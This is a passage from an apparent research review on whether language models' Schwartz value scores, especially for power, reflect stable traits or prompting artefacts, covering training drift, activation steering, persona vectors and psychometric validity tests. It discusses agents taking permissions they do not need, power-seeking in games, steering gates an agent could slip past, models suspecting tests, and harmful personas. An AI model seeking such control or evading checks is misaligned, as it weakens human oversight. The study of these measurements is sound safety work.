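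Seven models answered the PVQ-40. The average similarity between their maps of values and the human one, measured as one minus the Procrustes misfit, ranged from 0.74 to 0.87. This agrees with the earlier experiment by Rozen's group, in which prompts that named a priority also led models to reproduce Schwartz's circle of values.

The match depended on the mix of simulated people. An estimated 53 per cent of real people have no single dominant value. The best match was 0.83 on average. It came from a mix that used the model without any value instruction to represent these people, and used the other prompts in roughly the proportions found among real people.

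Yehudai and colleagues then checked whether the simulated respondents also behaved like people with those values. They correlated each value with each behaviour across these respondents and compared the pattern with the human one. The table shows how closely the two patterns matched, averaged over the seven models.

| Test | What the simulated person does | Match with the human pattern |
|---|---|---|
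| Charity game | Keeps a sum of money or gives it to a partner and a charity | 0.78 |
| Everyday behaviour | Reports how often they do 85 ordinary things | 0.73 |
| Personality | Rates 60 statements about themselves | 0.64 |
| Donations | Rates how likely they are to support nine kinds of cause | 0.45 |
| Helpfulness | Reports how often they help, share and comfort | 0.39 |

These results are good for simulating surveys but are weaker evidence about conduct, because most of the "behaviour" consists of more self-reports, and the money in the charity game wasn't real. The human pattern for that game also came from only 46 students. Yehudai and colleagues say they make no claims about the models' inner psychology.

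Models were less consistent in treating opposite values as opposed when the prompt named the value without describing it. The full description probably helps because it explains what Schwartz means by "power" and shares some ideas with the questionnaire. For example, a model that has just read that it values control over people has most of what it needs to answer the dominance items.

In another condition, the models saw no instruction, only a PVQ that a model with a value instruction had filled in. For GPT-OSS 120B, this worked slightly better than the instruction itself (0.68 compared with 0.66, averaged over the behaviour tests). For Qwen3 235B, the match fell from 0.56 to 0.17. Some models can therefore adopt a character from a completed questionnaire, which is another reason to ask each item in a fresh conversation when measuring the default assistant.

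### Changes on request and changes by accident

When an actor who has been asked to play a tyrant says in character that he loves giving orders, we don't conclude that his own values are unstable. But if he said the same after a game of chess, without being asked to act, we would start to doubt that he has a settled view or that our question measures it.

When a model's power score rises because the prompt asked for a power-loving character, the model has followed an instruction. The result shows what range of characters the model can play, but not how reliable its default score is. When the score rises after an unrelated chat, nothing in the prompt gave the model a reason to answer differently, so the change is direct evidence that the default score is unreliable.

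Many changes fall between these extremes. A description of poverty gives some reason to answer differently without asking for a particular value. The prompt "You are Gandalf" assigns a character but leaves the model to infer his priorities. Researchers need to say beforehand which way the score should move here. They would then count a rise in a villain's power score as good acting, and a rise in every character's power score after a longer chat as drift.

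A change in value scores can matter for safety even when the prompt asked for it. A company that deploys an agent usually gives it a role, and an agent told to be a ruthless negotiator may act on that role when it has access to real accounts. Its default power score would then be a poor guide to its behaviour. Kovač and colleagues point out that different uses call for different behaviour. A researcher simulating a population wants the model to take on any values the prompt asks for, while a developer worried about misuse may want an assistant that keeps its values even when a user asks it to play someone else.

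Mixtral 8x7B Instruct has been through both kinds of test. Its profile stayed fairly stable after unrelated chats (0.84), and with value instructions it came closer to the human value structure than any of the other six models (0.87 on average). It was much worse at keeping named characters in the same order, especially in long conversations. A described value may be easier to maintain than a named character, or it may fade just as quickly. Yehudai and colleagues gave the value instruction immediately before each test, so their results can't settle this. Repeating the PVQ after 40 messages about something else would show whether the described value lasts longer.

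## What training and internal measurements show about the source of a value score

The experiments so far changed what a model read. Researchers can also change the model itself, by training it further or by altering its internal activity while it writes. If a model rejects the power portraits and also turns down permissions it doesn't need, one tendency might cause both, or the model might have learned two unrelated habits. A questionnaire can't distinguish these explanations, but changing the model can help. If a single change inside the model shifts its ratings, free text and choices towards power together, a common cause becomes more likely. If only the ratings shift, the questionnaire probably measures little beyond how the model answers questionnaires.

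### From base model to assistant

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in two main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example requests with good replies. In preference training, they take pairs of replies with one marked as better and adjust the model to favour the better kind. A low power score could come from either stage or from pretraining.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through these two stages. They took base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters and saved copies, called checkpoints, as training went on. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and collected five replies to each. GPT-4o judged whether a reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. If $v_t(s)$ is the average probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$,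 the shift between two checkpoints is

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

so a rise in supportive replies from 20 to 35 per cent is a shift of 0.15.

The supervised fine-tuning comparison used two public datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's replies by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed the neutral share (0.01) but raised support by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the data, where 72.3 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

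Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. If a company trains its assistant on another chatbot's replies, the assistant may pick up that chatbot's attitudes as well as its style. This might be one reason assistants from different companies have such similar value profiles.

Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference training on two standard datasets with three algorithms (PPO, DPO and SimPO). They concluded that it caused little or no further change, but their figures are less clear-cut. On climate change, SimPO raised support by 0.27 and PPO by 0.20. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had. It seems that supervised fine-tuning can move stances further and faster than preference training, but that preference training can move them too.

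In the standard datasets, the better and worse replies differ mostly in style. To test replies that differ in values, the researchers took 9,453 prompts from those datasets and had a larger Qwen 2.5 model answer each with one reply supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive replies were marked as better, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalises the model for departing from its fine-tuned starting point. A company that marks down replies in which an assistant claims to want money or control would give its model the same kind of contrast, so preference training could easily lower a commercial model's power score.

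The experiment measures stances on public issues, not Schwartz values, and it starts from finished base models, so it can't show what pretraining contributed. The same method would work just as well with the PVQ-RR. If achievement ranked in the middle in the base model and dropped during fine-tuning, that would be good evidence that a trained rule about how assistants should talk lowers the achievement score.

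### Training models towards power and achievement

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained Llama 2 7B to match 154 profiles of ratings on Schwartz's ten values. In 14 profiles, one value or one group of related values was rated 6, the maximum, and the rest were rated 1. The other 140 came from real respondents to the European Social Survey. The training texts were about 8,000 arguments on social issues, each labelled with the values it expresses. Each model first learned to write arguments that fitted its profile, then to predict how far it would agree with a statement.

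Training matched models to their target profiles more closely than prompting did, at least on the PVQ-40. The average error was 0.076 after training and 0.108 when the researchers described the profile in the prompt, where 0 is a perfect match.

Choi and colleagues then gave the models harmful requests in 25 categories from two benchmarks and estimated how the weight on each value related to the share of harmful replies. Models trained to put more weight on power produced more hate speech and discrimination, but less harmful material on abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism and privacy violation. Models trained to put more weight on achievement produced less hate speech and less sexual content, which the researchers attribute to achievement's concern with success by society's standards.

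Surprisingly, training for power made models less willing to help with violence. Choi and colleagues found that the writers of the training arguments labelled "power" often say violence must be prevented. To that extent, the models had learned to care about order, which in Schwartz's theory is closer to security. Even more surprisingly, models trained for universalism, which means caring about everyone's welfare, were more willing to help with deception. Any single link deserves caution, because ten values and 25 categories give 250 estimates, and about a dozen of those would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

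The training texts contained almost no openly harmful language. An automated toxicity checker scored only five of the roughly 8,000 samples above 50 per cent, and none above 70 per cent. The models therefore can't simply have copied abuse from their training data. Subtler explanations remain possible, because a politely worded argument for treating some group badly could score low on toxicity.

When asked to continue provocative sentences, the value-trained models produced toxic text for 30.9 per cent of the prompts on average, compared with 17.0 per cent for the original Llama 2. Fine-tuning doesn't always cause such an increase, since the rate was 4.9 per cent for a model trained on Alpaca and 17.6 per cent for one trained to summarise chats. But the comparison included no model trained on the same arguments without a value profile, so practice in arguing about social issues could account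 for some of the increase. This problem doesn't affect the links between particular values and particular harms, since all 154 models had the same kind of training.

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) reports that training models on examples of 15 values, drawn from existing preference data, made them safer when the values were positive. The training also increased the expression of related values and sometimes of contrasting ones, which Schwartz's circle would not predict. Training on any of the 15 values made the models sound more human and flatter users more. Sounding more human could distort a power score, because a model that is readier to talk as if it were a person may stop rejecting portraits about wealth and ambition as inapplicable. Its score would then rise even though its priorities had not changed.

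A model can also express a harmful value because it is playing someone who holds it. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) found that the rate of harmful replies depended on which Schwartz value a persona was related to. Fine-tuning on safer replies reduced harmful replies while keeping the model fairly faithful to the persona. Replies that ignored the persona were even safer.

### Adding a value while the model writes

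Fine-tuning can change millions of weights at once, which makes it hard to say what the model has learned. Activation steering is a more targeted change, and researchers can switch it off. Each layer of a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which has 3,584 entries in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering relies on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that adding the right list of numbers will push the text towards the concept.

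Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, built such directions for Schwartz's ten values:

1. They collected a model's replies to 26,334 real user queries. For each value, GPT-4o-mini separated the replies that expressed it from those that did not.
2. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a reply, then over all the replies in each group, and subtracted one group's average from the other's: $v = \bar{a}_{\text{expressed}} - \bar{a}_{\text{not expressed}}$.
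3. While the model wrote new text, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer: $a^* = a + \alpha v$.
4. They compared the results with those of the unsteered model.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (3, 1) over replies that express power and (1, 1) over the rest. The direction is the difference, (2, 0), and with $\alpha = 4$ the researchers would add (8, 0) at every token.

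One set of directions came from replies to queries alone, and another from replies written under an instruction to prioritise the value. The table shows the effects of both sets, labelled "default" and "prompted", on Qwen 2.5 7B. The PVQ figures are averages over the ten values in English.

| Test | Default direction | Prompted direction |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ ratings, scale of 1 to 6 | +1.86 | +2.44 |
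| PVQ-40 answered in free text, scored 0 to 10 | +1.03 | +1.12 |
| Power-seeking in MACHIAVELLI games, steered towards power | +6.6% | +11.3% |
| Power-seeking in MACHIAVELLI games, steered towards benevolence | −3.2% | −3.1% |

Steering also changed the model's answers to dilemmas in which two values conflict, and steering directions made from English text worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. Ratings, free text and choices all shifted together, as expected if they share a cause. The game results connect Schwartz's power with power-seeking more directly than the correlations in earlier sections did. Steering towards benevolence had the opposite effect, which rules out the possibility that strong steering towards any value makes the model seek power.

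The default directions moved PVQ ratings by 37 per cent of the scale's range but free text by only 10 per cent. This may be partly because Han and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on the PVQ. The changes in the games are relative to the unsteered model, are reported without margins of error, and come from one small model that is now old.

A model seems to express a value by default through much the same internal activity as when a prompt tells it to, which bears on whether a default score reflects something different from a role. Han and colleagues removed from each default direction the part it shared with the prompted direction for the same value, and the default directions' average effect on the English PVQ fell from 1.86 to 0.23. When they instead removed the shared part from the prompted directions, those kept more than half of their effect (1.31 of 2.44). Removing the shared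 part also shortens a direction, which by itself weakens its effect.

### Side effects of steering

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, tried to limit the damage that steering does. They train a simple classifier to tell, from a model's activations $e$, whether a text expresses a value. The classifier computes $w^{\top}e + b$ and turns the result into a probability. Its weights $w$ also give the direction for steering, and the method adds just enough of it for the classifier to report the value with a chosen probability $P_0$:

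$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - w^{\top}e - b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the text falls short. If it already expresses the value strongly enough, the method adds nothing.

Three people judged replies from Llama 2 7B Chat and found that the method made the model prioritise the intended value in 79 to 87 per cent of cases. Adding a fixed amount of an average difference, as Han and colleagues did, succeeded in 47 to 52 per cent, and a role-playing prompt in 30 to 43 per cent. The method worked about equally well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value.

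But steering badly damaged the model's general ability. Its average score on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 0.476 to 0.272, little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Jin and colleagues therefore added a gate, a separate program that switches steering on only when a request seems to concern values. This brought the score back to 0.455.

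The gate creates a safety risk, because an agent might gain control during a task that doesn't seem to involve values. For example, a request to tidy up a company's user accounts could easily fail to trigger the gate, and the agent would then handle the permissions without any steering.

### What a direction called "power" may contain

The quality of a direction depends on the texts used to make it. When Jin and colleagues first had GPT-4o write examples for security, the texts that expressed the value were full of words such as "online", "digital" and "financial", while the contrasting texts were about other things. Of the 25 most frequent words in each set, 22 were not among the other set's 25. A direction made from these texts would partly represent computers and money. To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each example so that the people acted on the opposite value in the same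 situation, which reduced the number of unshared words to eight.

Even with matched texts, the direction for power seems to represent that value poorly. One way to inspect a direction is to see which words it makes more probable. In Llama 3 8B, the words for achievement included "perseverance", "persistence" and "Congratulations", which suggest effort more than the admiration Schwartz had in mind. The words for power included "politician", a Spanish or Portuguese word for politics, "however", "lifetime" and fragments of computer code. The direction may therefore represent politics as a topic as much as a wish for control.

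Jin and colleagues also report that steering succeeded less often for power than for other values, both with their own method and with the others they tried. They suspect the cause is limits in the models themselves. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' claim that power is deeply rooted, but Jin and colleagues' own method would also succeed less often if it had identified the direction for power badly.

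Directions can also represent personality traits. Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are found by the same subtraction. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language, from which it obtains the contrasting activations automatically. Developers can subtract the resulting direction to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced, or just monitor activity along it. Later work has added several of these directions together. For example, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adds one for each Schwartz value that a user prioritises.

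Han and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between their value directions and persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness.

| Direction | Altruism | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, default | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Benevolence, prompted | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Power, default | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Power, prompted | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Benevolence is closer to both traits than power is, as expected. But the prompted power direction has a positive similarity to altruism, which is hard to explain if it represents only the value of power. Instructions probably add a component of their own. Han and colleagues subtracted the default direction from the prompted one for each value, and the ten differences were fairly similar to one another (0.48 on average). Steering along the average of these differences made the model follow instructions better, even in translation tasks. The prompted power direction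 therefore partly represents doing what the prompt asks. Persona vectors probably share this component because they also come from prompts that assign a character.

### Whether steering reveals how the model normally works

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues provide the clearest warning against inferring too much from successful steering. In *Steering Geometry* (2026), they tested whether directions for 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity, are arranged like the value circle. Neighbouring values on a circle of 20 are 18 degrees apart, so the predicted similarity between two values $k$ steps apart is

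$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

They correlated these predictions with the actual similarities between directions in Qwen 3.5 9B. Some methods derive a direction from the model's activations on contrasting texts, as Han and colleagues did. Others search for a direction that makes the desired answers more probable.

| How the researchers found the directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
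|---|---|---|
| Average difference in activations (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Difference in sparse features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Search for the desired answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Search using preferred answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The search methods raised the target value about as well as the others, but their directions did not significantly match Schwartz's circle of values. A direction can make a model choose more "power" answers without representing power as Schwartz describes it, next to achievement and opposite universalism. Steering towards one value also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones with the methods based on contrasting texts, but mostly not with the search methods.

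The match to the circle is less certain than the published significance levels imply. Those levels were calculated as if the 190 pairs of values were independent, but the pairs come from only 20 directions. Many of the training texts also express several values, which could make neighbouring values look alike. When Abootorabi and colleagues gave priority to texts with a single label, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained.

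The base model matched the circle better than the instruction-tuned one with every method tested. This is some evidence that a model learns how human values relate to each other from ordinary text during pretraining, and that training it as an assistant then weakens the pattern. But learning that power conflicts with universalism doesn't give a model a preference for either. The level of its power score must have another source, plausibly supervised fine-tuning, given the shifts that Bhatia and colleagues measured.

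Successful steering also doesn't show that a direction determines what the model does without steering, since the same behaviour can have other causes. With $\alpha = 4$, Han and colleagues added four times the average difference in activations between replies that express a value and replies that don't, so the steered model may have been in a state it rarely reaches by itself. They also found that the direction that best detects a value isn't the best for steering. Classifiers trained on the same activations recognised value expression almost perfectly, but in Qwen 2.5 7B their directions raised PVQ scores by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the average difference.

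Removing a direction would be a better test than adding one. Researchers could record the activity along the power direction in an unsteered agent just before it takes a permission it doesn't need, then cancel that activity and run the task again. If the agent took fewer such permissions and its PVQ power score also fell, the direction would probably contribute to both.

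## How to tell a stable trait from an artefact of prompting

### Whose trait the score describes

Suppose researchers cancelled a model's power direction and saw its ratings and choices change together. They would still have to say what has the trait. The same weights (the numbers that training sets) answer millions of people, in many characters and under instructions that other companies write. A claim about power can concern any of the following:

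| What has the trait | What stays fixed | Where the claim has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Only the trained model | In any character and under any prompt |
| The default assistant | The model, with no instruction to play anyone | In ordinary conversations on any subject |
| A deployed product | The model, its system prompt, its tools and any memory | Wherever customers use the product |
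| A persona in one conversation | Everything written so far | In the rest of that conversation |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company puts before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight.

A claim about the weights is the hardest to defend. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is always playing a part. A language model continues text plausibly, so if the text opens by describing a helpful assistant, the model tends to write what such an assistant would write. If the conversation turns into a story about a rogue computer, the model may continue as the rogue computer. On this view, the underlying model has no preferences or goals of its own.

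The model doesn't commit to one character in advance either. Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot picks one only when asked to reveal it, choosing something that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object. A low power score might likewise come from one of several characters that fit the conversation so far.

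This account was about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues say they don't know how well it survives fine-tuning. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a later paper that develops the account, suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between playing a character with needs, desires and selfhood and being one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a newer view, the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026. It holds that later training leaves all the characters in place but makes the helpful assistant far more likely than the others.

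In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found internal evidence for such a privileged character. They recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 characters and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and tricksters to characters such as reviewers and analysts, and the default assistant lay close to the reviewers and analysts. In both Gemma and Llama, the characters least like the default assistant included the narcissist and the hoarder, which at least fits an assistant that rejects portraits about admiration and wealth.

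However, the default character is only loosely fixed. Coding and how-to questions kept the models in character, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own workings moved them away from it. On the PVQ, a model has to compare itself with people, so the questionnaire might shift the character that answers. Researchers with access to the weights could check this by measuring the model's position on the axis as it fills in the questionnaire.

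Internal measurements can also depend on the character the model is playing. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues (2026) on an internal direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an "evil" persona it was strongly active for phishing.

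It is sensible to attribute most published scores to the default assistant. A company that adds a system prompt needs to test its own product, especially if the product switches between models during a conversation. Fine-tuning can matter even more than a system prompt. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin recount, researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the resulting model gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions.

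### How much evidence a claim needs

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin proposed a dual-validity framework in 2025 that ties the evidence a study needs to the claim it makes. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) combines psychometrics, which is used to establish what a score means, with causal inference, which is used to test whether a change in the score came from what the researchers changed. Studies of language models often need both. Suppose a model's power score rises after it reads a story about a king. The rise may be chance if the score is unreliable, or the answer labels may have caused it if they also differed in the prompt with the story.

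The framework distinguishes four kinds of claim, and the demands grow from one row to the next:

| Kind of claim | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a useful tool | "It labels power in essays as well as people do" | Agreement with human labels, also under reworded prompts |
| The model behaves in a certain way | "It consistently gives power low priority" | Repeatable scores, suitable items, and the expected relations to other measures |
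| The model simulates people | "It answers as American teachers do" | The above, plus a match with data from those teachers |
| The model works like a human mind | "It rejects power by the process people use" | The above, plus experiments on its internal processes |

"This model does not value power" is best read as a claim about behaviour. To claim that the model values power less than people do, researchers also need measurement invariance, because they are comparing average scores.

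Calling a score a "value" can overstate what it measures. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends naming a score after the behaviour it measures, such as "low ratings of power portraits", and keeping the human name for cases where researchers have shown that the instrument measures the same thing in humans and models. In their review of the field, Ye and colleagues use the human names but define them, for models, as systematic patterns of response, without claiming anything about an inner state.

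### Tests that stay with the questionnaire

The weakest test is to repeat the questionnaire in fresh conversations. Lin suggests continuing until the 95 per cent interval for the average is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. If a power score has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, that takes about 24 runs. A steady average means the score isn't explained by random token choice. If scores vary widely between runs, no single run is reliable, though the average may still be informative.

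Repeatable scores are weaker evidence of a stable trait than they may seem. Some research software stores a reply and returns it when the same prompt is sent again, which looks like perfect stability. Lin compares the problem to putting a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The thermometer gives the same maximum reading every time, but that reading is a poor measure of the water's temperature.

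**Paraphrasing the items and reordering the options** is a harder test. Lin cites a study by Oh and Demberg (2025) in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. If a power score stays the same after such changes, a preference for particular words, labels or positions can't explain it. If it also stays the same when the paraphrases share few words with the original portraits, it probably doesn't come from memorised answers. A score that changes with the labels comes at least partly from the prompt, so it doesn't measure the value alone.

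The test is fair only if the prompt variants are versions of the same question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to have the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

**Reversed items** help detect a model that gives low ratings to everything. If a model gives low ratings both to someone who wants to give orders and to someone who gladly leaves decisions to others, it is probably just using the low end of the scale. Different ratings for the two rule out that explanation.

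**Disguised items**, such as a portrait of someone who ends up chairing committees, test whether a low score comes from the model recognising an unattractive value and giving the respectable answer. If the score stays low and a separate check shows that the model can't name the value, recognition is an unlikely cause. If the score rises towards the model's average, the obvious wording probably caused part of the low score, unless the disguise also made the portrait milder.

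Researchers can separate a trait from a temporary state by asking the questions **after unrelated conversations**. Going by the findings of Lu and colleagues, these should include one with a distressed user and one about the model's own nature. Coding and recipes alone would be too easy a test, because those subjects keep models in their default character. A score that stays stable across all the conversations can't be a product of one kind. If the score changes, researchers can't make a general claim about the default assistant, although a narrower claim about, say, a coding product may still hold.

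### Tests that change the method, the stakes or the model

A model could pass every test so far by answering questionnaires according to a consistent policy. A second method, such as scoring the model's free-text advice, can check for this. If models that score low on power in the PVQ also give power little weight in their advice, a habit specific to rating scales can't fully explain the low scores.

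Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret because either method could be at fault. Lin describes a test in which GPT-4 seemed unable to judge whether a character in a story knew that a remark would offend. When researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly. The direct question had measured its tendency to avoid committing to an answer. Different methods can also agree closely, and Lin cites Ma and colleagues (2025), who found that a word-association test predicted how positive or negative a model's writing was, with correlations above 0.85.

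**Choices with a trade-off** make the model give something up to get what it prefers. An agent might have to take extra steps or accept a lower chance of finishing its task. Such choices can also separate indifference to power from dislike of it, which the PVQ can't do. As before, let $w$ be the value an agent places on having access for its own sake. Suppose getting permissions that are useless for its task takes extra effort $c$. The agent will get them only if $w > c$. Now suppose it has those permissions by default and giving them up takes effort $d$. It will keep them if $w > -d$. An agent that never works to get useless permissions, but doesn't bother to give them up either, therefore has a $w$ between $-d$ and $c$. If $c$ and $d$ are both small, it is close to indifferent. An agent that keeps making the effort to give permissions up behaves as if it dislikes having them.

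If the agent accepts a worse outcome to avoid control it has no use for, its rejection of power extends beyond what it says. Sacrificing something to gain control that it knows it doesn't need is strong evidence against the claim that it doesn't value power, whatever the PVQ shows. However, an agent may also turn down control because it has learned to ask for narrow permissions as ordinary security practice, or because it suspects a test.

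Researchers can also tell a model to value power, let it act on this for a while, and see whether its score returns to its default when they remove the instruction. They need to keep the replies it gave under the instruction in the conversation, because a model without memory would start a fresh conversation unaffected by them. They should also delete the instruction from the system prompt without announcing it, since a model that returns to normal when told to may just be following another instruction. If the score goes back down, the model isn't simply continuing the character suggested by the recent text. If it stays high, the score reflects the conversation, and researchers shouldn't use it to support a claim about the default assistant.

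**Intervening on the model** is the strongest test. Lin cites a strict definition of validity by Borsboom and colleagues (2004), on which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. Steering the model along an internal direction comes closest to testing this. If ratings, free text and choices all shift together, as they did in the small Qwen model, that counts against the idea that they come from unrelated habits. If only the ratings shift, that direction isn't the common cause, though another might be.

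Steering could also help identify what a trait belongs to. Lu and colleagues found that steering a model away from the assistant end of their axis made it more likely to take on other identities. If its power score also rose, the low score would belong mainly to the assistant character. The steering would have to be mild, because strong steering often made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style.

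### How many prompts a reliable score takes

Researchers can put a number on how far a score depends on the prompt. They measure power in many models, with several wordings and after several kinds of conversation, then split the variance in the scores by source. Psychologists call this approach generalizability theory. Here is an invented example:

| Source of variance | Amount | What it means |
|---|---|---|
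| Model | 0.12 | Some models score higher than others across all prompts |
| Model by wording | 0.06 | A rewording moves some models more than others |
| Model by context | 0.12 | An earlier chat moves some models more than others |
| Residual | 0.24 | Chance between runs, and everything else |

Only the first amount reflects lasting differences between models. With $n_w$ wordings, each used in $n_c$ contexts and run once, the reliability of the average score is

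$$R = \frac{0.12}{0.12 + \dfrac{0.06}{n_w} + \dfrac{0.12}{n_c} + \dfrac{0.24}{n_w n_c}}$$

With one wording, one context and one run, the reliability is 0.12/0.54, or 0.22, so most of the difference between two models' scores would come from something other than a lasting difference between them. Crossing six wordings with six contexts takes 36 runs and raises the reliability to 0.77.

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability |
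|---|---|---|
| One wording, one context | 1 | 0.22 |
| One wording, one context, repeated | 36 | 0.39 at most |
| Six wordings, one context | 6 | 0.41 |
| One wording, six contexts | 6 | 0.50 |
| Six wordings, six contexts | 36 | 0.77 |

Repeating one prompt 36 times does slightly worse than using six different wordings, because repetition only reduces chance variation between runs. Repeated runs are still needed to measure that variation. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how rewording affects benchmark results, used one run per item and wording, so it treats its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper limit.

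The shares of variance due to repeated sampling and to the prompt can differ widely between measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that repeated sampling accounted for 34 per cent of the variance in fluency and the prompt for only 4 per cent. On another measure, sampling accounted for 11 per cent and the prompt for 36 per cent. A researcher therefore has to estimate these shares for power scores and can't take them from a study of something else.

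Models that score other models' writing add another source of variance. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same calls. Differences between the calls accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13 per cent in integrity scores. If power is as hard to score as integrity, a free-text power score could depend more on the scoring model than on the text.

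Averaging can't remove the effect of a choice that stays the same throughout a study, such as the temperature or the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error* recommends reporting how the result changes when that choice changes.

The formula compares models with each other, which limits what it can show about a single model. It ignores any shift in scores that a wording causes equally in all models. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calls this relative reliability, as opposed to absolute reliability, which counts such shifts as error. If wording and context each added a shared variance of 0.06, counting it would lower the reliability from 0.77 to 0.68. The formula would also give a reliability of zero if every assistant had exactly the same firm dislike of power, because the models would not differ. For a single model, the spread of its own scores across wordings and contexts is therefore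 more informative.

A reliability of 0.77 shows that a score is repeatable, but not that it measures a value. Suppose some models have learned to reject anything that sounds greedy and others haven't. This difference would appear under every wording and in every context, so it would count towards the 0.12 and raise the reliability. Yet the models might all behave the same way when they have the chance to take control.

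Low reliability can also hide a real link with behaviour. Lin notes that a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. If models' true tendencies correlated at 0.6 with a perfectly measured behaviour, scores with a reliability of 0.22 would correlate with that behaviour at only about 0.28, and scores with a reliability of 0.77 at about 0.53. Some studies that report no link between scores and behaviour may have missed one because they used too few prompts.

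### Comparing several values by several methods

Researchers can test what a repeatable score measures by measuring at least two values, each in at least two ways. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this comparison in 1959. If a power score reflects power, it should correlate more strongly with another measure of power than with an achievement score from the same questionnaire.

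The table gives invented correlations across a large set of models. "Choices" are decisions that agents make during tasks, such as whether to take permissions they don't need and whether to claim credit for work.

| Pair of scores | If the scores reflect the values | If they reflect a questionnaire habit |
|---|---|---|
| Power in the PVQ and power in choices | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Achievement in the PVQ and achievement in choices | 0.50 | 0.05 |
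| Power and achievement, both in the PVQ | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Power in the PVQ and achievement in choices | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the last column, the PVQ scores for power and achievement agree closely because some models reject every self-interested portrait and others don't. Without the second method, a researcher might mistake the 0.75 for support for Schwartz's theory, since power and achievement are neighbours on the value circle.

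Neighbouring values such as power and achievement should correlate somewhat, so it also helps to include an opposing value like universalism. If raw universalism scores rise with raw power scores, the models probably differ mainly in how high they rate everything.

The main practical difficulty is again finding enough distinct models. Lin warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people. Each model counts only once in these correlations, so a study of 25 models could miss all but the strongest ones.

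### Verdicts on "this model does not value power"

Before testing the claim, researchers should make it more exact. For example, they might claim that the default assistant of one model version, with no system prompt, gives low priority to status and control. Suppose its centred power score is −1.5. Depending on the other results, this same number could lead to any of three verdicts:

| Test | Artefact of wording | Stable way of answering questionnaires | Trait across methods |
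|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases and reordered options | Power changes rank | Power stays low | Power stays low |
| Reversed and disguised items | No clear pattern | Score may rise when the value is hidden | Power stays low |
| Unrelated conversations | No clear pattern | Power stays low | Power stays low |
| Free-text advice | No link to the score | No link to the score | Gives power little weight |
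| Useless permissions | No link to the score | May take them | Doesn't pay to get them |
| Steering | No consistent effect | Mainly ratings move | Ratings and choices move together |

If the score is an artefact of wording, researchers should withdraw the claim they based on it, since another reasonable prompt would have supported a different claim. The model may still tend to avoid or seek power, but this questionnaire hasn't measured that tendency.

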